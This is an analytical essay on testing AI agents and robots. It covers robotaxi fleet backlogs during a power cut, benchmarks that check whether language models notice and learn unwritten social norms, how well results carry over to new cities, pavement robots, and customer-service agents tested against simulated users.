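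When San Francisco's traffic lights went dark in December 2025, robotaxis sent remote workers more requests than they could keep up with, and a backlog formed. No test of a single car could have found this fault. Suppose the workers can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number they receive to 40, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask for help will wait another ten minutes for an answer, perhaps in the middle of a junction.

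An operator can't predict this delay from the failure rate for one car at one dark signal, because the delay depends on how many other cars are asking remote workers for confirmation. It can test for the delay by simulating the whole fleet during a power cut, with as many remote workers as would really be on duty, and increasing the number of dark signals until the waiting times become unacceptable. It can then hire more workers, let cars cross without confirmation where that is safe, or limit how many cars operate at once. If it lets cars ask less often, it should repeat the tests of individual crossings, because some of the successful crossings in San Francisco may have depended on a remote worker's answer.

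## Testing whether an agent can learn unwritten norms

The duty to stop for a school bus is written law, so engineers could program it and a camera on the bus could record each violation. Many other norms are known only to the people who keep them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new employee in a care home. She has to find out where she can walk without disturbing residents, when she may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. None of this is written down, and she learns it mostly by watching others and being corrected. A care robot would have the same problem, and its designers couldn't list the answers for every home, for the same reasons that nobody can write a complete contract.

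### Knowing, noticing and learning

The robot would need three separate abilities. Knowing a norm means answering correctly when asked about it, for example whether to knock before entering a resident's bedroom. Noticing a norm means applying it when nobody has mentioned it, for example by knocking when a nurse sends the robot to fetch glasses from a bedroom. Learning a norm means finding out one that the robot could not have known beforehand, such as that the armchair by the window belongs to a particular resident.

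Early benchmarks tested whether models know social norms. Social Chemistry (2020) tests how language models reason about everyday situations using rules of thumb that people wrote. NormBank (2023) is a collection of about 150,000 entries that sorts norms by social and cultural setting. These benchmarks were a sensible start, but a model can answer such questions from its training data, and a right answer doesn't show what the model would do while working on another task.

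### NormAct: noticing a norm that nobody mentions

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice norms that their instructions don't mention. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. In each scene, the model sees a picture from a robot's point of view, receives an ordinary goal, such as getting to the other side of a street, and plans a series of actions. It can reach the goal in an acceptable way, such as using the crosswalk, or an unacceptable one, such as walking straight across. The picture contains everything that makes the norm relevant.

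GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned all 550 scenes. They reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials but followed the norm in 24.7 percent. The researchers then repeated the scenes with a category cue, which names a broad topic such as traffic rules, and with a specific cue, which states the rule.

| Cue | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
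| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Category | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Specific | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Merely mentioning the topic raised compliance by 19 percentage points, so the models had evidently learned many norms that they hadn't applied. They kept out of private rooms in 0.7 percent of trials without a cue and in 71.3 percent when told the rule.

Some of the other low scores are more debatable. Without a cue, no model washed a used dish or returned a shared object, although the models reached the stated goal in more than 60 percent of those trials. A model that stops once it has done what it was asked may be following its instructions literally, and some users would prefer that to a robot that does unrequested chores. The score doesn't distinguish following instructions literally from failing to notice the norm.

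To find out what the models were missing, Zhao, Song and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help. Five general norms retrieved from NormBank raised its compliance only from 21.6 to 24.5 percent. A written description of the relevant objects and people that mentioned no norms raised it to 67.1 percent, nearly as much as stating the rule (70.4 percent). The researchers conclude that the hard part is identifying which details in the picture matter, rather than knowing norms in general.

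This is probably right, but the comparison somewhat overstates it. People wrote the descriptions, so when one mentions the queue, a person has already picked out the detail that matters. The researchers also didn't check whether the five retrieved norms were relevant. A fairer test would add descriptions of the same length that mention unimportant details too. The researchers did train a small model to write cues from the picture and the goal, and these cues raised Gemini's compliance to 50.2 percent without a person choosing the details.

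A model can also notice the norm and still fail to satisfy both it and the goal. Even with the specific cue, the models reached the goal and followed the norm in only about half of the trials. As the cues became more explicit, failures to identify the norm fell from 47.3 to 12.5 percent of trials, but cases where a model sacrificed either the goal or the norm for the other rose from 6.8 to 21.9 percent.

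### Inferring a norm from what people do

NormAct uses norms that a model could have read about. To learn a new one, an agent has to infer it from behaviour, and Bayes' rule describes how strongly each observation should count:

odds after observing = odds before × (probability of the behaviour if the norm exists / probability if it doesn't)

Suppose a robot sees ten people in a row walk around a marked area of floor. If a norm forbids entering the area, each person avoids it with probability 0.95. If there is no norm, each still avoids it with probability 0.6, because some people's routes don't cross it. Each person who walks around it multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58, and ten of them multiply the odds by about 99. If the robot initially believed that one in 20 such areas was off limits, it should now be 84 percent sure that this one is.

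An eleventh person then walks through, and nobody objects. If the norm exists, 5 percent of people enter and four-fifths of them get a rebuke, so an entry without a rebuke has a probability of 0.01. Without the norm, 40 percent of people enter and nobody minds. The entry therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.01/0.4, or one-fortieth. The evidence for the norm falls from 99:1 to about 2.5:1, and the robot should be only 12 percent sure that the area is off limits.

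Partial compliance therefore slows learning. If nobody ever reacts to an entry, the robot needs to watch about 14 people, on average, to reach odds of 99 to 1 when 95 percent comply, and about 50 when 80 percent comply. Patchy enforcement also slows learning, because rebukes are strong evidence and the robot sees fewer of them. Suppose people mistakenly rebuke one person in 1,000 where no norm exists. Under the figures above, a single rebuke then multiplies the odds by 40, as much as seeing eight people walk around the area. The robot will see a rebuke about once in every 25 people if four-fifths of entries draw one, but only once in 100 if one-fifth do.

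The calculation also assumes that people decide independently. If all ten walked around the area because the floor was wet, they all had the same reason, and the robot shouldn't count it ten times.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a learner that works this way. The setting is a simulated orchard beside a river that gets dirtier unless someone cleans it. The learner starts with 68 candidate norms, such as "don't take apples from someone else's territory" or "cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30 percent polluted". For each candidate, it predicts how an agent that wanted apples but respected the norm would act, and compares this with what the others do. These predictions take the place of the 0.95 and 0.6 in the example. As with the models that infer drivers' preferences,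 their accuracy depends on how well the learner models what people want.

The learner assumes that everyone follows the same norms and that they are all certain what those norms are. This simplifies the problem by letting it pool evidence from everyone it sees. After watching three experienced agents for 300 steps, it had learned most of their five norms, although nobody punished anyone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that trial-and-error methods need, but their learner starts with a list that contains the right answers, and those methods don't.

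Even after 300 steps, the learner gave an average probability of only 0.4 to the norm that farmers must pay the cleaners, because a farmer had to chase a moving cleaner to pay and often failed. The learner couldn't distinguish a duty that people find hard to fulfil from one that doesn't exist. A robot would make the same mistake when drivers want to make way for an ambulance but have nowhere to go.

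It also learned many norms that nobody held. By the end it had found 83 percent of the real norms, but only 32 percent of the norms it accepted were real. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent polluted, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. Its accuracy fell as it watched for longer. A quarter of the way through, 47 percent of the norms it accepted were real, although it had found far fewer of the real norms by then.

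### Why benchmarks use pointless rules

To test whether an agent can learn a norm, a tester needs one that the agent hasn't already read about. Benchmarks therefore use "silly rules", a term from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018). The paper calls a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit. Breaking a silly rule, such as a dress code, has no direct material effect on anyone, although people may take the rule very seriously.

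The main example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine that learned only the useful steps would leave out most of these practices, even though they are norms. One man makes overlong arrows with brightly coloured feathers, and the others mock him.

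Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules, such as dress codes, help people judge whether their group still enforces its rules. If someone ignores a dress code and others object, an onlooker learns that they would probably also object to theft, without anyone having to steal. In simulations, groups of 100 agents were more likely to survive an unfounded loss of confidence in enforcement if they had many silly rules that were easy to uphold. These groups also broke up faster when enforcement had actually collapsed, which the researchers count as an advantage because membership was no longer worth having. When silly rules were hard to uphold, groups with many of them collapsed quickly.

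Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found a related benefit in a game where agents collect berries. One of the 24 kinds is poisonous, but the poison takes 100 steps to work, so an agent can't easily tell which berry harmed it. In one version, any agent that eats the poisonous berry appears to the others to change colour, and they earn points by punishing it. In another, the same happens to agents that eat one of the harmless kinds as well. Agents in the version with the extra taboo learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and did better in the middle stages of learning, apparently because they got more practice. But the game marked the offenders, so the agents never had to work out which berries were forbidden.

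These results come from simulated agents under chosen assumptions, so they don't establish why human groups have dress codes. A benchmark doesn't depend on that explanation. It uses silly rules because a model that follows one must have learned it during the test.

The disadvantage of testing with silly rules is that most real norms offer more clues. A newcomer who sees people keep away from an armchair can guess that it belongs to somebody, because she knows how people treat each other's belongings. Silly rules lack such clues, so an agent that does badly with them might still learn the norms of a real care home quite well.

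### NormGym: learning a hidden norm

Li, Zhang and colleagues built NormGym around silly rules. A newcomer enters a simulated café, drawn as a grid, with between five and nine other agents. It has an ordinary task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It must also obey one of 50 hidden norms, which fall into four families:

- access, such as leaving only by the left door
- procedure, such as never moving on two consecutive turns
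- coordination, such as queuing in a line that bends to the left
- allocation, such as filling the seats from left to right

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. All the other agents follow it except one, so the newcomer has violations to watch. A red X immediately marks any agent that breaks the norm. After each step, the model under test writes down what it thinks the norm is. The researchers then freeze its last answer and test it in three new episodes in the same café and three in a different layout, such as a bank or library. They arrange each episode so the shortest route breaks the norm.

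The main score is joint success, the percentage of episodes in which the newcomer completes its task without a single violation.

| | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout | Task completion, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
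| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Four smaller open models scored between 0 and 4 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so it had failed mostly because it hadn't learned the norm. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only three or four points lower in a new layout, which suggests that they had learned mostly a rule rather than a route through the café.

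The differences between scores are less precise than the decimals suggest. Each percentage comes from 150 episodes, but the three episodes for each norm depend on the same learned belief. If those three always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 50 independent results, and the 95 percent margin around Opus 5's score would be about 14 points either way. Opus 5 may well be better than GPT-5.6 Sol at learning unwritten norms, but an 11-point lead isn't enough to show it.

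The human figure of 88 percent counts only the best result on each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random set of 25, so on average four people tried each norm. If each person had a 40 percent chance of mastering a norm, at least one of four would succeed 87 percent of the time (1 − 0.6⁴). The 88 percent is therefore compatible with an average person doing worse than Opus 5. Li, Zhang and colleagues say that they only wanted to show that people can solve the tasks, which the figure does show, but comparing Opus 5 with a typical person would require the average human result.

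Joint success also prevents an agent from passing by doing nothing. The researchers trained simple reinforcement-learning agents for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties, one of these designs completed every task in the café but had a joint success of only 6.7 percent. With penalties for violations and collisions, it completed only 10.7 percent of tasks and spent more than half its steps waiting, which a tester who counted only violations might have mistaken for following the norm well.

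### What the models learned from, and what they ignored

The models improved their beliefs most after breaking the norm themselves. They learned less from seeing others punished and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents broke this imaginary rule 173 times without receiving a red X, but the model kept its belief until it received one itself. With the figures from the marked-floor example, two unpunished breaches would have cut the odds of such a rule by a factor of 1,600.

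The design of the test may explain some of this. The model's memory holds the last ten steps and a few earlier ones that involved sanctions, so it soon loses most of the compliant behaviour it sees. Its records also include whether the newcomer was punished, but apparently not whether others were. Even so, at about three contradictory moves per step, its memory would have held some 30 of them at any time, which should have been enough. Human participants, by contrast, mostly said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

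Outside a simulation, a robot that has to offend people before it learns their norms would be a serious problem. It would offend someone in every new place, and if a norm protects people from harm, breaking it even once may hurt someone.

The models also inferred rules that didn't exist, as the Bayesian learner had. In Opus 5's final beliefs, 43 percent of the separate rules were spurious, such as an order to keep clear of doorways, and another 29 percent repeated the instructions. Opus 5 still had the highest joint success, because an unnecessary restriction doesn't reduce joint success unless it prevents the agent from finishing the task. A tester could detect these beliefs by adding episodes that an agent can't finish in time if it obeys nonexistent rules.

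An agent that merely copies the others can seem to have learned a norm. To check for this, the researchers returned to eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave the other agents a harmless habit that nobody enforced, such as all using the same exit. The model still scored 100 percent on six of the norms. It did worse on the other two, and in one of them it mistook the other agents' pauses for a rule about queuing and giving way.

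*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a small language model can learn a hidden norm when it joins two others that are discussing difficult exam questions. The other two follow the norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because", and answer "No response." to any message that breaks it. They never tell the newcomer what it did wrong. A record of the last ten discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norm, even when the researchers used a much stronger model in its place. Results improved considerably when they added a separate component that infers the norm and edits the newcomer's messages before they are sent.

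But when the other models had quirks that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied these too. The versions that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks, and they kept copying them even when the researchers penalised unnecessary copying. Wynn and colleagues point out that children also imitate pointless actions, but less often when they see another explanation for them or when copying has drawbacks.

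The two tests differ in ways that could explain the gap. A red X identifies an offender at once, while "No response." could be a reaction to anything in a long message. The NormGym check also used only norms that the model had already mastered, which makes copying less likely. People who disapprove of a stranger may go quiet or move away, so real sanctions are often closer to "No response."

Li, Zhang and colleagues found that training helped only a little. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it to judge other agents' moves raised its accuracy at that task from 53.4 to 79.9 percent, but its joint success in the full test stayed at zero. Training it both to judge moves and to choose its own raised joint success to 13.7 percent (seven of 51 episodes), the best result. The model still barely changed its beliefs after watching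 others. Because it was small, this is weak evidence about what training could do for a larger model.

### Melting Pot: unfamiliar partners

NormGym changes the norm and the layout, but the same planning program controls all the other agents. Melting Pot, an older benchmark for agents that learn by reinforcement, changes the partners instead. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, describe the method as an equation:

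substrate + background population = scenario

The substrate is the physical world, such as an orchard and its rules for how apples grow. Developers may train their agents there for as long as they like. For the test, the evaluators add a background population of agents that the tested agents have never met. The tested agents have to cope with the strangers' habits without retraining. The original suite had more than 80 such scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the same procedure.

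Leibo and colleagues explain the design with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. In "visitor" mode, the tested agents are outnumbered, and many of these scenarios test whether a newcomer can recognise the majority's conventions and follow them. In "resident" mode, the tested agents are the majority and must cope with a few strangers. In "universalisation" mode, copies of a single agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. It can reveal problems that no test of a single agent would find, such as the large number of robotaxis that asked for help at once during the San Francisco power cut.

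However, Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the tested agents, which can rise when they break a norm. Suppose eight agents share an orchard and take turns cleaning the river, and each collects 40 apples. If a tested agent replaces one of them and never cleans, it might collect 60 while the other seven get 35 each. The group's total falls from 320 apples to 305, but the tested agent's score rises by half. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring how the background population fares, and studies of norms that use Melting Pot should report that figure too.

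### What a harder test would vary

NormGym is easier for an agent than a care home, as its designers acknowledge. The people in it follow scripts, only one of them is a habitual offender, the norm never changes, and every violation draws a sanction that everyone sees at once. The obvious next step is to vary compliance and enforcement, for example by letting 20 percent of agents break the norm and sanctioning only one violation in five. A tester could then plot joint success against each rate to see where it collapses. Delays also matter because, if a rebuke may come up to five steps late, any of the newcomer's last six actions could have caused it.

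Sanctions also differ between communities. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, a study of human learning, notes that metanorms, the informal rules about how to enforce norms, vary substantially across societies. An agent that treats silence as permission will do well where people complain openly and badly where they consider complaining rude. A test could keep the norm the same and change only how people react to violations, from a sharp word to a glance.

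Norms also change, and *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes the risk that robots will keep obsolete ones alive, for instance by learning from old children's stories. If a learner assumes that norms are fixed, the longer it has watched, the slower it is to notice a change. In the marked-floor example, suppose the robot has seen 100 people avoid the area when the norm lapses. It would need to watch about 38 more people before the evidence for and against the norm was equal, or about 380 more if it had seen 1,000. A tester could change the norm halfway through the learning period and count how many steps the agent takes to adjust. The agent also shouldn't adjust too readily, since a single unpunished violation doesn't show that the norm has lapsed.

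Replacing the scripts with real people would let an agent ask questions, which none of these benchmarks allows. A new employee who isn't sure about the armchair can ask whose it is, but NormGym's agents can only move or wait. A test that allowed questions could apply a small penalty for each one, since a robot that asked about every chair would be a nuisance. It would also reward an agent for recognizing when it is unsure.

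Finally, these tests reward an agent for obeying whatever norm the group enforces. Six of NormGym's 50 norms assign doors or seating areas to agents by social group, which the simulation shows by shirt colour. In a café with real people, a rule like that could be unlawful segregation, and an agent with perfect joint success would help uphold it. A car that learned local driving norms this way might learn to roll through stop signs. Before testing an agent for real use, the evaluator should decide which norms the agent ought to refuse, include some of them in the test, and count obeying them as a failure.

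## Judging whether a result holds in another domain

The best models in NormGym kept most of their score when the researchers moved a norm from the café to a library or a bank. These settings were similar, because all of them were grids full of scripted characters. Companies want results to hold across much larger differences. A robotaxi operator would like its record in Phoenix to count in London, and a developer who has tested an assistant on simulated customers would like to use it with real ones.

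Someone who applies a result to a new setting may be making one of three claims. A score claim is that the number still holds, for example that a car that fails twice per million km in Phoenix will also fail twice per million km in London. A ranking claim is only that the better of two systems will still be better. A method claim is that the same kind of test would work in the new setting, though its result there is not yet known.

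A good score in one domain doesn't show that a system is ready for another, though people often argue as if it did. For example, a company might say its car is ready for London because it has 85 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in American cities. At most, that score supports ranking the car above human drivers in London, and even that assumes London's drivers are no safer than the Americans in the comparison.

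### What has to match

A claim that a test score will hold in another domain requires four things to match. Whatever makes the system succeed or fail in the test must also operate in the new setting. The system must meet each kind of encounter about as often, or the tester must know the difference and correct for it. Within each kind of encounter, people must behave alike, which includes breaking the rules in similar ways. Norms and sanctions must also be comparable. For example, a car that learns from other drivers' honking that it has waited too long will learn little in a city where drivers rarely honk.

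A claim that one system outperforms another still holds in a new domain if the differences between the domains affect both systems equally. If rain doubles every car's failure rate, the car that fails least in dry weather also fails least in rain. The ranking can change when a difference affects one system more than the other, as these invented figures show.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability, ordinary cut-in | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
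| Failure probability, driver running a red light | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Failures per million km in the old city (1,000 cut-ins, 2 red-light runners) | 0.0030 | 0.0035 |
| Failures per million km in the new city (1,000 cut-ins, 6 red-light runners) | 0.0070 | 0.0045 |

Car A is safer in the old city and car B in the new one, although neither car has changed.

A claim about a method can hold in another domain even if none of the four match, because the tester will measure everything again. But the new setting must contain what the method measures, such as rules that someone can state and harm that someone can count.

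### Reweighting a result for a new city

The last row of the table is an example of reweighting. The tester keeps the failure probabilities from the old city, multiplies each by the new city's exposure, and adds the results, as in the residual risk calculation. This requires only a roadside count of how often people in the new city cut in and run red lights, which the tester can finish before the first autonomous car arrives.

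Reweighting fails when the new city contains something that nobody tested. Suppose it has trams, which the old city lacked, and a car will meet 50 of them per million km. Nobody has measured how likely the car is to fail when it meets a tram, so there is no probability to reweight.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they apply a study's result to people who weren't in it. According to *Transportability without positivity* (2023), the usual methods require every relevant combination of characteristics in the target population to also occur in the study. When some combinations are missing, researchers commonly either narrow the target population or stop adjusting for the characteristic responsible. For the car, narrowing the target would mean avoiding streets with trams, which is safe but shrinks the service. Dropping the adjustment would mean treating a tram as a kind of bus, which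 is a poor guess because a tram can't swerve. The paper proposes combining the statistics with a simulation model instead, which for the car would mean simulating trams and keeping the measured results for everything else.

*Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) offers a framework for assessing how sensitive an estimate is to a gap of this kind. The tester can do something similar with the trams. If the target is 0.01 failures per million km, car B still meets it as long as it fails in fewer than about one in 9,000 tram encounters. By the 3/n bound, showing that would take about 27,000 runs without a failure.

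*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) explains that researchers can't adjust for a characteristic that completely separates the study from the target, such as the type of hospital when they apply results from teaching hospitals to community clinics. Similarly, if a car's record comes only from cities where people drive on the right, researchers can't learn how the car will perform where people drive on the left by reweighting that record.

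Reweighting can also fail when the two cities share a scenario class but people behave differently within it. In one city, drivers who run red lights may be speeding up to catch the end of an amber light, while in the other, they may creep across at night after looking both ways. The car's chance of avoiding a collision differs between these cases, even though both are classed as running a red light. A tester can check by rerunning a sample of the old scenarios with speeds and timings recorded in the new city. If the failure rate changes, the class was too broad and needs splitting.

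The problem remains even within the same city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that drives in the same city in a different season. Weather, route and traffic data may suggest that the new season is milder, but according to the paper, existing frameworks don't specify how much weight to give that judgement. Its method combines the record from before the change with weighted evidence from after it, so the operator needs less new driving than it would without the earlier record.

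### From one city to the next

Robotaxi companies move into new cities several times a year. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* reports that Waymo had opened to the public in ten American cities by early 2026 and planned to launch in London later that year. Baidu's Apollo Go operates in Wuhan and other Chinese cities.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites Waymo's own figure of 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, in four metropolitan areas. For a claim about a fifth area, the relevant sample size is closer to four than to 170.7 million. If a car met its safety target in all four cities, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of cities where it would miss the target would still be 53 percent. With ten out of ten, the bound would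 fall to 26 percent. Both figures assume that the operator picked its cities at random, but operators presumably start where they expect their cars to do well.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it ignores what engineers know about why a car succeeds. They can look for whatever is different in the next city, as Waymo did when it added scenarios for San Francisco's larger groups of pedestrians. The argument that a car will succeed in a new city should rest more on that kind of comparison than on the number of miles driven.

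A failure in one domain is stronger evidence about another domain than a success is. The software fault behind the school bus violations of autumn 2025 appeared in both Atlanta and Austin because self-driving cars in both cities ran the same release. A violation in one city was good evidence that cars in any other city with school buses had the same fault. If the cars had committed no violations in Atlanta, that would have been much weaker evidence that they would behave correctly in Austin, where the buses' lights might look different or their routes might follow wider roads.

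*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that cities differ in road geometry, traffic rules and interaction patterns. Driving software that learned by imitating people in one city can therefore fail in another, with uncomfortable manoeuvres and a higher risk of collision. Developers usually collect data on human driving in the new city and retrain the software on it, which the paper calls slow and expensive. Retraining also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, as any change to the software does.

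It is less clear how much of the difference between cities comes from driving culture. *Learning to Drive in New Cities* attributes interaction patterns to road layout, junction design and traffic density, whereas Dong, van Arem and Farah say a socially compliant car must respect local driving cultures, among other things. A tester could separate the effect of culture from that of roads and traffic by filming the same type of junction in both cities, at similar traffic volumes, and counting rolling stops and waves. If the counts match, reweighting by junction type should be enough; otherwise, each city needs its own simulated drivers.

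The human benchmark also needs replacing. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that counting crashes per mile doesn't by itself make a comparison fair, since the result also depends on geography, operating conditions and the operational design domain (ODD). An early study of 7.1 million Waymo miles found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. If human drivers in a new city have half as many crashes per mile and the car's rate stays the same, its advantage shrinks to 60 percent. If calmer traffic halves the car's rate too, the advantage is still 80 percent. Only local data can show which case is closer to the truth.

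### From roads to pavements and corridors

Like a car, a delivery robot on a pavement must predict where people will go and decide who gives way. But serious injuries are rarer at walking speed, and hardly any written rules apply on pavements. A crash rate would therefore miss most of what people mind, such as a robot following them too closely or driving between members of a family.

Researchers call this field social robot navigation. Francis and colleagues set out its best-known guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023). Their criteria include whether a robot is safe, comfortable to be near, easy to read and polite. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) argues that benchmarking is still not standardised and that researchers can bias it to suit their own story. It adds that there is often no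 evidence that the usual measures, such as success, safety and distance from people, match how people perceive the robot. It proposes learning a measure from people's ratings of whole journeys, taking context into account.

Some studies measure the effect on people directly. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) records how many goals the robot and the person each reach per second, how much each turns unnecessarily per metre, and how sharply each speeds up or slows down. Participants also rate their discomfort and workload. This design is useful because a person who has to keep turning and braking is hindered even if she never complains. The study's team score, however, averages the goals that robot and person reach. A robot that reaches a goal every 10 seconds while the person needs 20 gets the same team score as one that needs 20 seconds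 while the person needs 10. Testers should report the robot's and the person's results separately, as they should for the residents and visitors in Melting Pot.

A robot's ratings may depend on who gives them. In *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025), people watched two-dimensional animations of 24 laboratory experiments and rated how unobtrusive, friendly, smooth and far-sighted the robot was. These viewers may judge a near pass differently from the person whose path the robot cut across. *Point of View* (2026) notes that most studies either skip people's ratings or collect them in scripted laboratory settings with few participants. It cites exceptions, including a study by Babel and colleagues, who put a cleaning robot in a railway station and gave passers-by a questionnaire.

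There is some evidence that road norms carry over to pedestrian spaces. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) asked 116 people in the United States and Canada about a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or airport. They randomly assigned each person to imagine being a pedestrian or a passenger, and showed them sketches of nine situations. When everyone was walking the same way down a corridor, the pedestrians preferred the cart to keep left, and their most common reason was that faster vehicles drive on the left. The researchers conclude that people expect the cart to follow common traffic rules around groups, even where those rules don't officially apply.

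The two groups disagreed about what should happen when the cart was stuck behind someone. Most of those imagining themselves as pedestrians would have moved aside to the right, often because being followed made them anxious or because they feared being hit. Most passengers wanted the cart to stay behind, and 11 said it shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way. A robot that trailed people until they moved would therefore look successful in a log, even if some of them moved out of fear.

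The participants in this survey responded to sketches, so their answers show what people expect rather than what they would do with a real cart behind them. All of them came from countries that drive on the right, so a score from the survey would not carry over to Britain or Japan, where the same norm would presumably put the cart on the other side. Researchers elsewhere might be able to reuse the method, which is to start from the local traffic rules and then ask both the people on board and the people in the cart's way.

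### From vehicles to agents that serve customers

A software assistant that changes flight bookings also works with people who follow instructions only partly, and its standard test closely resembles closed-loop simulation. In that test, τ-bench (Yao et al., 2024), one language model plays the customer and another is the agent under test. The customer model gets a goal and some constraints, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent gets a database, tools for changing it and a company policy. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the expected result. The benchmark has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline.

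*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecoms setting in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer's actions. Agents did significantly worse there than when they worked without a user. The setting is closer to real support work, where a customer may skip a step or say they did something they didn't.

As with simulated drivers, the result depends on how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the same customers as the models did, with the same agent, in all 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customers, and succeeded in 77.8 percent of tasks with the most helpful ones.

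The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They tended to give all their details at once, and were politer and wordier than people. Short messages made up 29 percent of the human messages but 1 percent of GPT-4o's. People also complained ("This is ridiculous"), while the models more often politely suggested trying something else. A complaint is a sanction, and the models in NormGym learned mostly from sanctions. An agent that learned from these simulated customers would get fewer warnings that it had made a mistake.

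Agents succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users than with people, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to greater realism. In a small trial on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings about how people behave made some features more human but lowered the overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

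In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared groups of people. They chose 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent had never completed in five attempts with a simulated customer to tasks it had completed every time. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each tried four. The "gap" below is the average absolute difference between the agent's success rates with real and simulated customers across the six levels.

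| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Gap, percentage points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The difference between the American dialects was statistically significant once the researchers included older participants, but the differences between countries were not. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded with 52.1 percent of Standard American English speakers and 33.4 percent of African American Vernacular English speakers, although the second group had only 22 people. A single average for "American users" would hide this gap.

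A small error in the average can also hide larger errors in opposite directions that cancel out. The agent's average on these tasks was 50 percent with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2 percent with American participants. But with people, it succeeded in 30.8 percent of the tasks it had never completed in simulation, and in only 39.0 percent of those it had completed three times out of five. Part of this mismatch is probably chance. An agent that really succeeds one time in five will fail all five attempts 33 percent of the time, so some of the tasks it never completed in simulation were not impossible for it.

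The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62 percent of the failures with people, compared with 40 percent of the simulated ones, and attributed the difference to ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's own mistakes, although the larger problem was how the agent handles mistakes made by customers.

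### Whether the ranking survives

So the scores don't carry over from simulated to real customers. But developers often need only a ranking, to decide which of two versions to release. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) examined a common shortcut in which simulated customers talk to each version, a language model grades the conversations, and developers choose the version with the higher grade. They ranked 25 agent configurations by these grades and by the database check, and the two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.94.

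Much of that agreement came from pairs in which one agent was far better than the other. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the grader ranked the worse one higher 31 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval ran from about 12 to 50 percent, and random guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time. More than half of the pairs among the better agents were this close, and developers usually have to choose between agents in such pairs.

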